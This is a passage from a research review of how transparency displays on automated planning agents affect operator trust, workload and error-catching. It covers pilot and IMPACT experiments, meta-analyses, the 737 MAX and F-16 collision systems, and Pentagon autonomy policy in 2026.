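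It is also hard to say which landing was best in scenarios where the facts differed. The researchers had no independent ranking, so they pooled the pilots' rankings. In those scenarios, the average match between individual pilots and the pooled ranking was 0.72 with the control display and 0.48 with the logic display. The explanations may have drawn only some pilots towards the planner, or the pilots may have disagreed about how much a nearby hospital mattered.

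### Less checking, but not everywhere

In a follow-up, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues put the planner into a more realistic ground station. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators and had to find landing sites for six aircraft at once, under time pressure. As before, the display showed no assessment, a chance of success, or a chance of success with reasons. In each scenario, the best option had at least an 80 per cent chance of success for three aircraft and between 40 and 65 per cent for the other three.

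Trust again rose with transparency, and the pilots checked the underlying information less often. Without an assessment, they checked the airport weather or approach charts for 62 to 65 per cent of recommendations, compared with 28 to 44 per cent with either fuller display.

Seeing the chance of success helped them decide where to spend their limited time. When the recommended landing was low-risk, they looked at other options in 74 per cent of cases without an assessment, but in only 38 per cent when shown the chance of success. When it was high-risk, they looked at other options in about three-quarters of cases, whichever display they had.

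Adding the reasons made almost no further difference to how much pilots checked, and it did not give them a full understanding of the planner. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested a way of making decisions that was effectively the one the planner already used.

The experiment cannot show whether it was safe for pilots to check less. The planner always recommended the available landing that it calculated to be least risky, so pilots who stopped checking were no worse off. Sadler and colleagues say in their summary that pilots agreed with the planner more as transparency increased, but the increase was not statistically significant. Even a clear increase would have shown only that pilots accepted good advice more often. The test would have been harder if the planner had missed a closed runway.

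### What professionals bring to the screen

The effect on trust looks larger among the pilots than among students. Based on the published test statistics, the display accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in trust in the study by Ho and colleagues and 29 per cent in the follow-up, after setting aside differences between pilots. The figure for students with the squad robot was about 10 per cent. But the studies used different questionnaires and displays, and with only 12 people an effect has to be large to reach significance, so significant results from such small groups tend to overstate the true effect.

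Small groups also make it easy to miss an increase in workload. Ho and colleagues found no significant effect on workload, but the pilots rated it lowest with the value display and higher when the reasons were added. The navigator experiment had almost three times as many people, so it is better evidence that a fuller display doesn't have to feel more demanding.

The effect on time seems to depend on how much work the display saves the operator. Navigators and the students in the second IMPACT experiment took longer when they had reasoning to read. Students in the Australian experiments were faster with the fullest display, which did arithmetic for them. Such a display saves less work for a professional who can judge a situation at a glance.

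Professionals also start with firm ideas about the task. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which many pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and wind. Those who chose a worse landing to get a longer runway tended to crash. An explanation is valuable to such a pilot because it contradicts a habit that a student wouldn't have. In the 2014 study, some pilots ignored the scale the researchers gave them and rated a landing as safe because they knew they could fly it. Their agreement with the planner was therefore low partly because they defined "safe" differently.

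Pilots are used to particular displays. Some wanted weather reports in the standard aviation code instead of ordinary words, and wanted the planner to describe the weather as "at minimums" (the lowest conditions in which a pilot may land) rather than the visibility as unsafe. In the follow-up, pilots most often asked for fewer menus. Many wanted the local weather always on the screen and the chart for the recommended runway to open automatically. Such changes would make the planner's advice easier to check without adding more explanation.

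Experts may still need reasons. All 12 pilots in the 2014 study preferred the logic display, and one said it showed him something he would otherwise have missed. Preference is weak evidence, as the second IMPACT experiment showed, but the pilot's remark suggests that an expert's display should emphasise what an expert could miss, such as a crosswind that rules out an otherwise attractive runway, rather than what any pilot knows, such as that a long, dry runway is good for landing.

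The participants were experts in flying, navigating or running a reactor, but not necessarily in supervising an agent that does that work. The ground operator's job did not yet exist when Sadler and colleagues tested it, and the reactor operators had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant. None of these experiments tested novices with the same display, so the results can't separate the effect of experience from differences in the task. A direct comparison would need both groups, enough practice for each to learn the new job, and some bad advice for them to catch.

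## What the reviews say about workload and performance

The ship's navigators understood their system better with a fuller display and did not rate the work as harder, while reactor crews seem to have gained little from an agent with its own screens. Several reviewers have pooled experiments like these. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft give the usual reading of those reviews, which is that more transparency can go with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher perceived workload. The evidence for better accuracy is fair but disputed, and the evidence on decision time and workload is weaker because much of it consists of studies that tested for an increase and did not find one.

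### From five studies to eighty-one

Bhaskara's 2017 report covers five studies from the US Army Research Laboratory and its partners, all of which used simulated military tasks. She doesn't say how she searched for them. Only three of the five measured workload, three measured decision time and one measured situation awareness.

She concludes that showing an agent's reasoning tends to improve performance, but that adding more information does not reliably improve it further. In the first convoy experiment, the benefit of seeing the agent's reasons was no longer significant when the display also gave the age of each report. In a 2015 study, people planning routes for a foot patrol and a robot used more fuel when the display added predictions to the reasons. Results for trust and usability were inconsistent across studies.

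Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft followed this with a journal review in 2020. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), a set of slides comparing the reviews, describes it as a narrative review of five studies organised by the SAT model. The review has the same lead author and number of studies as the 2017 report, so it is probably closer to an update of that report than to a second body of evidence.

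Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed a wider range of work, covering 17 articles on safety-critical tasks, both military and civilian. Their review appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024, and it forms the first part of van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. It follows PRISMA, a standard for reporting how reviewers search for and select studies. The reviewers grouped the experiments by whether people responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents, or only monitored them. For the first two kinds of task, they found that transparency had a promising effect on awareness and performance without adding workload. They did not extend that conclusion to monitoring.

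Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) is the most extensive review, covering 81 studies by Rajabiyazdi's count and calculating average effects. Rajabiyazdi also did a meta-analysis for her doctorate at the University of Toronto. The table compares the five reviews.

| Review | Method | Studies | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara (2017) | Narrative | 5 | Reasons help; further detail often doesn't | No difference in the 3 studies that measured it |
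| Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) | Narrative | 5 | Accuracy can improve | No cost found |
| Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) | Systematic | 17 | Mostly better | No added cost, except that monitoring is left open |
| Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) | Meta-analysis | 81 | Fewer errors | No cost found |
| Rajabiyazdi (2023) | Meta-analysis | 46 eligible, 10 pooled | Average benefit not established | Not yet pooled |

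A newer meta-analysis by Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, found that adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change, reliably reduces workload. This result has little bearing on transparency, because handing over part of the job should reduce workload whether or not the machine explains itself.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives the averages from the 2023 meta-analysis. These averages compare more transparency with less or none.

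| | Overall | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If these are standardised differences, as is usual in such work, a value of 1 is one standard deviation. Suppose people without transparency make an average of 20 errors in 100 decisions, with a standard deviation of 6. An effect of −0.99 would reduce that average to about 14, a large improvement.

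The last column shows that transparency reduced errors less than half as much when the automation failed as in routine work, though failures are when a military operator most needs the display. Transparency also increased dependence about four times as much during failures. Depending more on an agent that has just failed ought to produce more errors, yet errors fell. The two averages may come from different experiments, or "dependence" may include going back to the automation once it has recovered. Either way, the figures can't show that transparency made people depend on automation only when they should.

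In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi was stricter about which experiments to combine. She accepted only randomised experiments in which people faced some uncertainty and risk, and found 46, of which 30 measured task performance. She then pooled ten that compared a display with the same display plus one more type of information, and could not conclude from them that transparency improves performance on average.

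Her statistical model assumes that the true effect differs from one system to another, so it gives both an average effect and a range within which the effect in a new system is likely to fall. If the average improvement were 0.4 and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 95 per cent of systems would fall between −0.6 and 1.4. A designer could therefore build a display that made operators perform worse, even though the average effect was positive.

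The two results conflict less than they appear to. Ten studies leave a wide margin of error, so her comparison could have missed a real benefit. It also isolates a single added item, such as the agent's reasons, whereas the larger meta-analysis includes displays that added several things together. In the summary of a talk to TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi argues more broadly that there is little evidence for transparency as a generalisable principle, because different versions of it have produced contradictory results even in similar settings. This variation in results supports her claim better than the failure to establish an average benefit does.

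### How much extra workload a study can miss

None of the three studies in Bhaskara's report that used the NASA-TLX questionnaire found a significant difference in workload. This is reassuring only if the studies could have detected any difference large enough to matter.

Some real scores help here. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, had students in Beijing work with agents that assigned unmanned vehicles and kept a vessel on course. Among the 22 students in their transparency experiment, NASA-TLX scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points out of 100. Suppose a study has 50 participants, 25 with each of two displays, and their scores vary by the same amount. The 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the two averages is:

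2.01 × 8 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 4.5 points

If the group with the fuller display averages 3 points higher, the interval runs from −1.5 to 7.5. The researchers would report no significant difference, although their data fit a rise of 6 points just as well as they fit no rise.

To put 6 points in context, 12 students in another experiment by Xu and colleagues rated their workload 8.5 points higher when they monitored two agents at once instead of one at a time, with the same total number of tasks. A display that added half as much load as a second agent would matter to anyone planning how many vehicles to give one operator. A study with 25 people per display would miss an increase of that size slightly more than half the time. Three such studies would all miss it about one time in six, so several null results would not rule it out.

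The size of rise a study can detect depends heavily on its design and on the spread of the scores. The last column below shows the smallest true rise that a study of 50 people would detect four times in five. For the lower two rows, the calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores.

| Design | Standard deviation | Margin of error | Rise detected 4 times in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
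| 25 people per display | 8 | ±4.5 | 6.5 |
| 25 people per display | 16 | ±9.1 | 12.9 |
| 50 people, each using both | 8 | ±2.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 people, each using both | 16 | ±4.5 | 6.5 |

The first IMPACT experiment and the later squad robot study had each person use every display, so their null results deserve more weight than the one from the earlier squad robot study by Boyce and colleagues, which compared separate groups.

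To show that two displays are about equally demanding, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a rise in workload they could tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below that limit. With a limit of 3 points and a standard deviation of 8, this would take at least 56 people per display, even if the two averages were identical.

Even in a large sample, the overall workload score can obscure a change in one of its six ratings. If reading an explanation adds 12 points to mental demand but leaves the other five ratings, including physical demand, unchanged, the simple average rises by only 2 points. Some researchers therefore want a measure that does not depend on how hard the work felt. In *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019) address the concern that extra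 information may increase workload by adapting a capacity coefficient. Psychologists use such coefficients to infer from response times how efficiently people process additional information.

### Where the effort goes

An explanation could take as much effort to read as it saves in working out the agent's reasons. Even a precise measurement of total workload would then show no difference, although the explanation had both added and removed work. The balance could be different for an experienced operator, who has less to work out.

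When the display does a calculation for the operator, it can remove more work than reading it adds. Xu and colleagues gave all their students the formulas behind the vehicle scores, but only the fuller display showed the calculation. It also analysed the vessel's abnormal readings to help with the diagnosis. With this display, workload fell by 5.6 points (by their statistics, the true fall is probably between 3 and 8), and accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 per cent. The fullest Australian displays, which also did arithmetic for people, lowered workload too. These results are good evidence that help with a task makes it easier, but weaker evidence about explanations that leave the operator with the same work to do.

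Workload can also stay level because people stop doing part of the job, as when participants tested by Loft and colleagues checked the agent's advice less often. Judged by a workload questionnaire alone, the display then appears to have no drawback. Whether it has one depends on what the skipped checks would have caught, and in that experiment accuracy did not suffer.

Most laboratory tasks also leave people enough time to read an explanation without neglecting anything else. Tatasciore and Loft tested short time limits and found that their fuller display still helped, but that display saved people arithmetic. Their result doesn't show whether a display that only adds sentences to read would help under the same time pressure.

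### When a fuller display took longer

A few experiments did find drawbacks, mostly slower performance. Fuller displays slowed participants in the second IMPACT experiment, by Stowers and colleagues, and the navigators tested by van de Merwe and colleagues. They also slowed the Swedish fighter pilots, who rated the work as slightly harder with the fullest display. In the second experiment of the 2015 patrol study, people spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included reasons.

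In all four, the display added information that people had to combine with what they already had. The second IMPACT display, for example, put most of the reasoning in a panel away from the map. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir also noticed that results varied with how well designers had integrated the added information into the main display.

The first experiment in the patrol study found no increase in time. The second added a robot, and participants had to watch its battery and fuel as well as guide the soldiers. The extra information apparently began to slow them once they had more to combine it with. This fits the worry about control stations, where an operator may have a dozen vehicles to think about, but it is only one comparison, and the two experiments differed in more than the number of resources.

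This account comes from looking back over a few results, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could give operators the same facts in two forms, with and without a second task. One form would list a 20-minute journey and a 14-minute storm delay for the operator to add, and the other would show the total of 34 minutes. If the account is right, operators should take longer as the second task gets harder only when they have to add the times themselves.

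### How many independent results there are

Later reviews draw on many of the same experiments as earlier ones, so the five reviews provide less evidence than their number suggests. Bhaskara's five studies used four tasks, because the two IMPACT experiments shared one. If something about the IMPACT task makes explanations unusually useful, such as a backup plan that is always right when the first is wrong, it affects both results and every review that includes them.

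The Australian work is similarly concentrated. The University of Western Australia's research records link the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues to a single transparency project, led by Shayne Loft, that ran from 2019 to January 2025. Loft also co-authored the 2020 review. A laboratory that keeps its task constant can compare its own experiments more cleanly, but a designer would learn less about a new control station from ten experiments with one task than from ten with different tasks.

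Xu and colleagues adapted their vehicle assistant from the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, in which greater transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. In their own experiment with students in Beijing, accuracy improved with greater transparency. The study was not a replication, because the students also worked with the vessel agent and the displays were different, but it supports Rajabiyazdi's point that similar settings can give opposite results.

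Researchers also tend to leave out unfavourable findings when they summarise each other's work. Three small errors of this kind make transparency look better than it did in the experiments. The executive summary of Bhaskara's report lists the 2015 patrol study among those that found no effect on response time, although the body of the report describes longer times in the study's second experiment. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite the second IMPACT experiment as showing better accuracy without longer decision times, although its participants were slower. Short writes that no study has reported a significant fall in accuracy with more transparency, but the 2021 experiment did.

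Publication bias could add to this. Small experiments that find a clear benefit are easier to publish than those that find nothing, so an average of published results can exceed the true effect. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this bias in 2023, and she also names incomplete and selective reporting as limits on her analysis. In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with different explanations of a machine-learning aid. She found no evidence of benefit on any measure. The experiment appeared in conference proceedings, so a reviewer who searched only journals would miss it.

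For workload, researchers may instead have an incentive to find no effect. Designers of transparent displays hope for "no significant increase", so they have little reason to recruit another fifty people to look for one. Meta-analysts also can't pool results from a paper that reports only that the difference was not significant, without averages and standard deviations. Rajabiyazdi's slides give the number of eligible experiments that measured workload as 24 in one place and 20 in another. Pooling even 20 of them could narrow the margin of error to a point or two, if the researchers can still supply any missing averages and standard deviations.

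## From laboratory displays to military control stations

Most experiments on agent transparency took place in simulators, often with an agent whose mistakes the researchers had scripted. Barnes and colleagues, who work for the laboratory behind much of this research, concluded in 2017 that shared decision-making between people and agents showed great promise but needed more research before it was used in large-scale operations. Conditions at a working control station could make a transparent display more or less useful than it was in the laboratory.

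### What changes in service

Training could make a transparency display either more or less useful. A crew that has used a planner for a year may already know why it passes over the nearer drone, and so have less need of the display. But the crew has also had time to learn the display, and in one of the Australian experiments the fuller display helped only after practice. Barnes and colleagues add that gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in one's own attention affected how people worked with the Army's agents. A military service can take these factors into account when it selects and trains people.

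Operators can also lose skills. Someone who approves plans all day but rarely makes them may become worse at recognising a bad plan, even when the screen explains it well. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate draft of the defence policy bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects essential warfighting skills.

Military operators work long shifts and seldom have only the agent to watch, whereas missions in the convoy experiments lasted about half an hour each. An operator may see correct recommendations for hours and then get a wrong one while answering the radio. In the Australian research, transparency did not offset the harm from a second task.

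In the laboratory, participants could usually trust the map. In the field, a sensor can mistake a tractor for a launcher, and an enemy can cause such mistakes deliberately. If the display shows that the agent identified a launcher by its outline and heat, a heated decoy of the right shape would fool both the agent and an operator who checks those two reasons.

As a possible remedy, *Navigating Team Cognition* (Carraway, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a display that records a plan's assumptions, such as the expected weather or the absence of enemy forces, and highlights where events differ from them. An operator could then see that an assumption had failed before anyone knew why. The proposal is a concept with a rough drawing, and nobody had tested it when the paper appeared.

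A display also depends on a radio link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that lethal autonomous weapons could operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems might not work. Without a working link, the operator's screen would show a vehicle's last report instead of its present state. Design rules therefore have to limit what the weapon can do when the display is out of date. For example, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets by themselves after losing contact.

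Finally, a student who accepts bad advice loses at most part of a bonus. Barnes and colleagues expect the public, at least initially, to be far less forgiving when a computer's error causes deaths than when a person makes the same mistake. An operator who fears blame might study the explanation more carefully or might reject good advice to be safe, and experiments with small cash incentives can't show which.

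### When the agent is rarely wrong

The agent in the IMPACT laboratory experiments was wrong in three of eight missions. Few commanders would keep using a planner that erred this often, and a more accurate one gives the operator fewer mistakes to catch.

In an invented example, a fuller display cuts the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept from 50 to 30 per cent and adds 3 seconds to every decision. If r is the share of recommendations that are right, then the extra time spent for each wrong acceptance avoided is:

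3 ÷ [(1 − r) × (0.50 − 0.30)] = 15 ÷ (1 − r) seconds

Over 100 decisions, the display always costs 300 seconds, but what it buys depends on the agent.

| Agent's reliability | Wrong recommendations | Wrong acceptances avoided | Extra time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 37.5 | 7.5 | 40 seconds |
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 150 seconds |
| 99% | 1 | 0.2 | 1,500 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 15,000 seconds |

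At the reliability used in the IMPACT experiments, the display seems worth the extra reading time. But at 99 per cent reliability, the operator spends an extra 25 minutes reading for each mistake avoided, and at 99.9 per cent, more than four hours.

The table omits the consequences of a mistake. Spending an extra 25 minutes across 500 decisions is too much to prevent a wrong acceptance that sends a drone on a ten-minute detour, but it is well justified if the mistake would send a convoy into an ambush. The timing of the delay also matters, since three seconds make little difference on a quiet patrol and a great deal during a missile attack.

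It also leaves out good advice. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable gives 99 good recommendations for every bad one, so small changes in how often operators accept the good ones have a large effect. If the display raised correct acceptance by 2 percentage points, it would save about two good plans in every 100 decisions, ten times the number of bad plans it helped operators stop. If it instead lowered correct acceptance by 1 point, operators would reject about five more good plans for every bad one it helped them stop. When an agent is very reliable, explanations may help mainly by stopping operators from overruling correct advice.

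The assumed drop from 50 to 30 per cent may be too optimistic. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the fuller display didn't help people catch more of the wrong plans from an agent that was right 90 per cent of the time.

An agent that can identify its doubtful recommendations could reduce the explanation time needed to avoid each wrong acceptance. Suppose it explains only the 10 recommendations in every 100 that it rates least reliable, and these contain half its errors. At 99 per cent reliability, the explanations would take 30 seconds and avoid 0.1 wrong acceptances, or 300 seconds for each one avoided. The operator would get no help with the other half of the errors, which are in recommendations the agent rates as more reliable.

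Using agents that fail often lets experimenters collect enough wrong recommendations to compare displays. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 30 per cent in the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, a study needs about 93 wrong recommendations with each display, even if every decision is independent. An agent that is right 62.5 per cent of the time produces that many in about 250 decisions, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time takes about 9,300. Laboratory studies can therefore show that a display can expose mistakes, but they are poorly suited to testing whether people will still look for mistakes after a month without any.

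### Control stations with military users

For IMPACT, the Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of a full control station, which military personnel evaluated instead of students. They used the whole system, and its transparency was not varied. If someone manages more vehicles with such a station than with a simpler one, it may be because the planner computes the routes rather than because it explains them.

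In November 2018, an allied version of IMPACT took part in Autonomous Warrior, an exercise at Jervis Bay in Australia with participants from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The exercise used real vehicles, so it tested the station with actual radio links, weather and machines from different makers, which a laboratory simulation can't do. The station again included transparency features, but the exercise did not measure their effect. To do that, the organisers would have had to give operators comparable decisions with and without the explanations, and to know which recommendations were wrong. That is hard to arrange with real vehicles, because a bad recommendation could run a boat aground.

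The Army began soldier experiments with robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers in cramped, moving crew stations inside modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled surrogate robots built on old M113 personnel carriers. The experiments tested the whole concept, including the vehicles, the radio links and the division of work among the crew, and did not isolate the effect of transparency.

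Much of the soldiers' work was also remote driving, which leaves little machine reasoning to display. The trials are better evidence about whether crews can use a screen while their own vehicle is moving than about whether explanations improve their judgement. A useful next step would be to have the same crews do the IMPACT task at one of these stations, choosing plans with each of two displays, both while moving and while stopped.

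### A collision system that acts by itself

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a rare example of a system in service that overrides its operator. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. When the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. As the automatic recovery approaches, two chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display.

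The chevrons show when the system will act, but not why. That may be enough for this job, because the system has one purpose, which every pilot shares, and nearly every pull-up is to avoid the ground. The chevrons let a pilot who is flying low on purpose see how much room is left before the system takes over.

Lyons and colleagues studied the views of Air Force test pilots and reported in 2016 that their trust depended on whether the system avoided nuisance activations, whether its manoeuvre resembled what a pilot would do, and whether training had demonstrated its reliability. These are mostly facts about how the system behaves, which fits Miller's proposal to build understanding before the mission. The study did not compare pilots with and without the chevrons, so it can't show how much the cue contributed.

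The system has also saved pilots who had lost consciousness and could not have used a display. Transparency can help in such cases only beforehand, by giving pilots a reason to leave the system switched on. Operators of a planning agent, by contrast, have to judge each recommendation while they are busy.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Skraaning and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case of hidden automation. The crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The software involved, MCAS, relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. An alert meant to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because it functioned only on aircraft with an optional indicator.

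The pilots of the first aircraft lacked information at every level of the SAT model. They couldn't see that MCAS was moving the tail (Level 1), that it was acting on a false reading (Level 2), or that it would push the nose down again after each correction (Level 3).

The second crash suggests that the display was not the only problem. By then, Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told airlines how to recognise the symptoms and switch off the electric trim, the motor through which MCAS moved the tail. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but at their speed they could not move the tail far enough with the hand wheel. They apparently turned the electric trim back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. They knew more than the first crew but still lacked a workable way to act on that knowledge, which Johnson and colleagues would call a failure of directability.

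The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents can show that hidden automation is dangerous, but nobody varied transparency, so they cannot show how many lives a better display would have saved. The aircraft's later record cannot show this either, because Boeing changed the MCAS software along with the alerts and the training. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly.

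### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, turns some of these concerns into policy. So that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets, the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform;
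- provide transparent feedback on the system's status;
- provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Most of this is SAT Level 1 information plus a way to intervene. The interface rules do not mention reasons, predictions or uncertainty, although these helped people most in the IMPACT experiments. A separate clause calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". That is closer to Level 2, but an engineer who can explain the system after a mission might satisfy the clause even if the operator learns nothing during the mission.

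The directive requires a programme to test the weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and those tests would be a good opportunity to count how often operators accept bad recommendations. But the directive sets no standard for results, such as a minimum share of bad recommendations that operators must reject.

The wording has moved towards transparency. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for "traceable" feedback on system status, which the 2023 version changed to "transparent". The 2023 version also added the example about dividing actions between operator and system, and the clause about data sources.

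Both versions say that weapons should allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither explains what level is appropriate or who decides. It also points out that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official said at a briefing that the change was a matter of house style.

The rules are narrower than their title might suggest, because they exclude unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. They would therefore not apply to the squad's supply robot. Planning software may also be excluded unless it counts as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, the interface rules could cover much of the software that recommends plans.

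The directive may not last in its present form. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid revision if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

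The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 text. Congress may also intervene. According to the Arms Control Association, the House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the issues in the more detailed Senate draft, but it is uncertain whether the Senate's rules will pass.

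### From approving plans to monitoring them

Changes in doctrine could matter as much to operators as changes in the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing them. The principles refer to future systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them, whereas humans currently start the actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

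If operators move from approving actions to monitoring them, the best laboratory evidence will apply less well. In the IMPACT and Australian experiments, nothing happened until the participant chose a plan, so every recommendation prompted a decision. The operator of a system that acts without approval has to notice a problem and interrupt the system. This task is closer to watching the squad robot, for which researchers measured understanding but not reliance. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's favourable conclusion about transparency also excludes monitoring.

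The planning software is changing too. On the day of the Bloomberg report, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting. If these agents use language models, they can produce a fluent reason for any plan, but that reason may not match what led to the recommendation, whereas the laboratory explanations did. In 2021, Chen listed generating explanations in real time and showing operators a learning system's new capabilities as open challenges.

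A fair test of a language-model planner would therefore need at least three groups of operators. The first would see only the plan, the second would also see the model's explanation, and the third would instead see the plan with facts they could check independently, such as fuel, distance and the age of each report. Comparing the groups would show whether the model's explanation helped operators judge the plan or only made them more likely to accept it.

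The public evidence from 2026 is more about how the Pentagon builds AI systems than about how well operators catch the systems' mistakes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Officials from six of the projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Officials from four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI.

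Ten projects are too few to represent three hundred, and some were at an early stage. A team that has identified risks may also have looked harder than one that hasn't. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, which is more worrying for operators. Without monitoring records, a unit can't tell whether its agent is right 90 per cent of the time or 99, or whether that figure has fallen since the last software update. It therefore can't work out how much time its operators should spend reading explanations.
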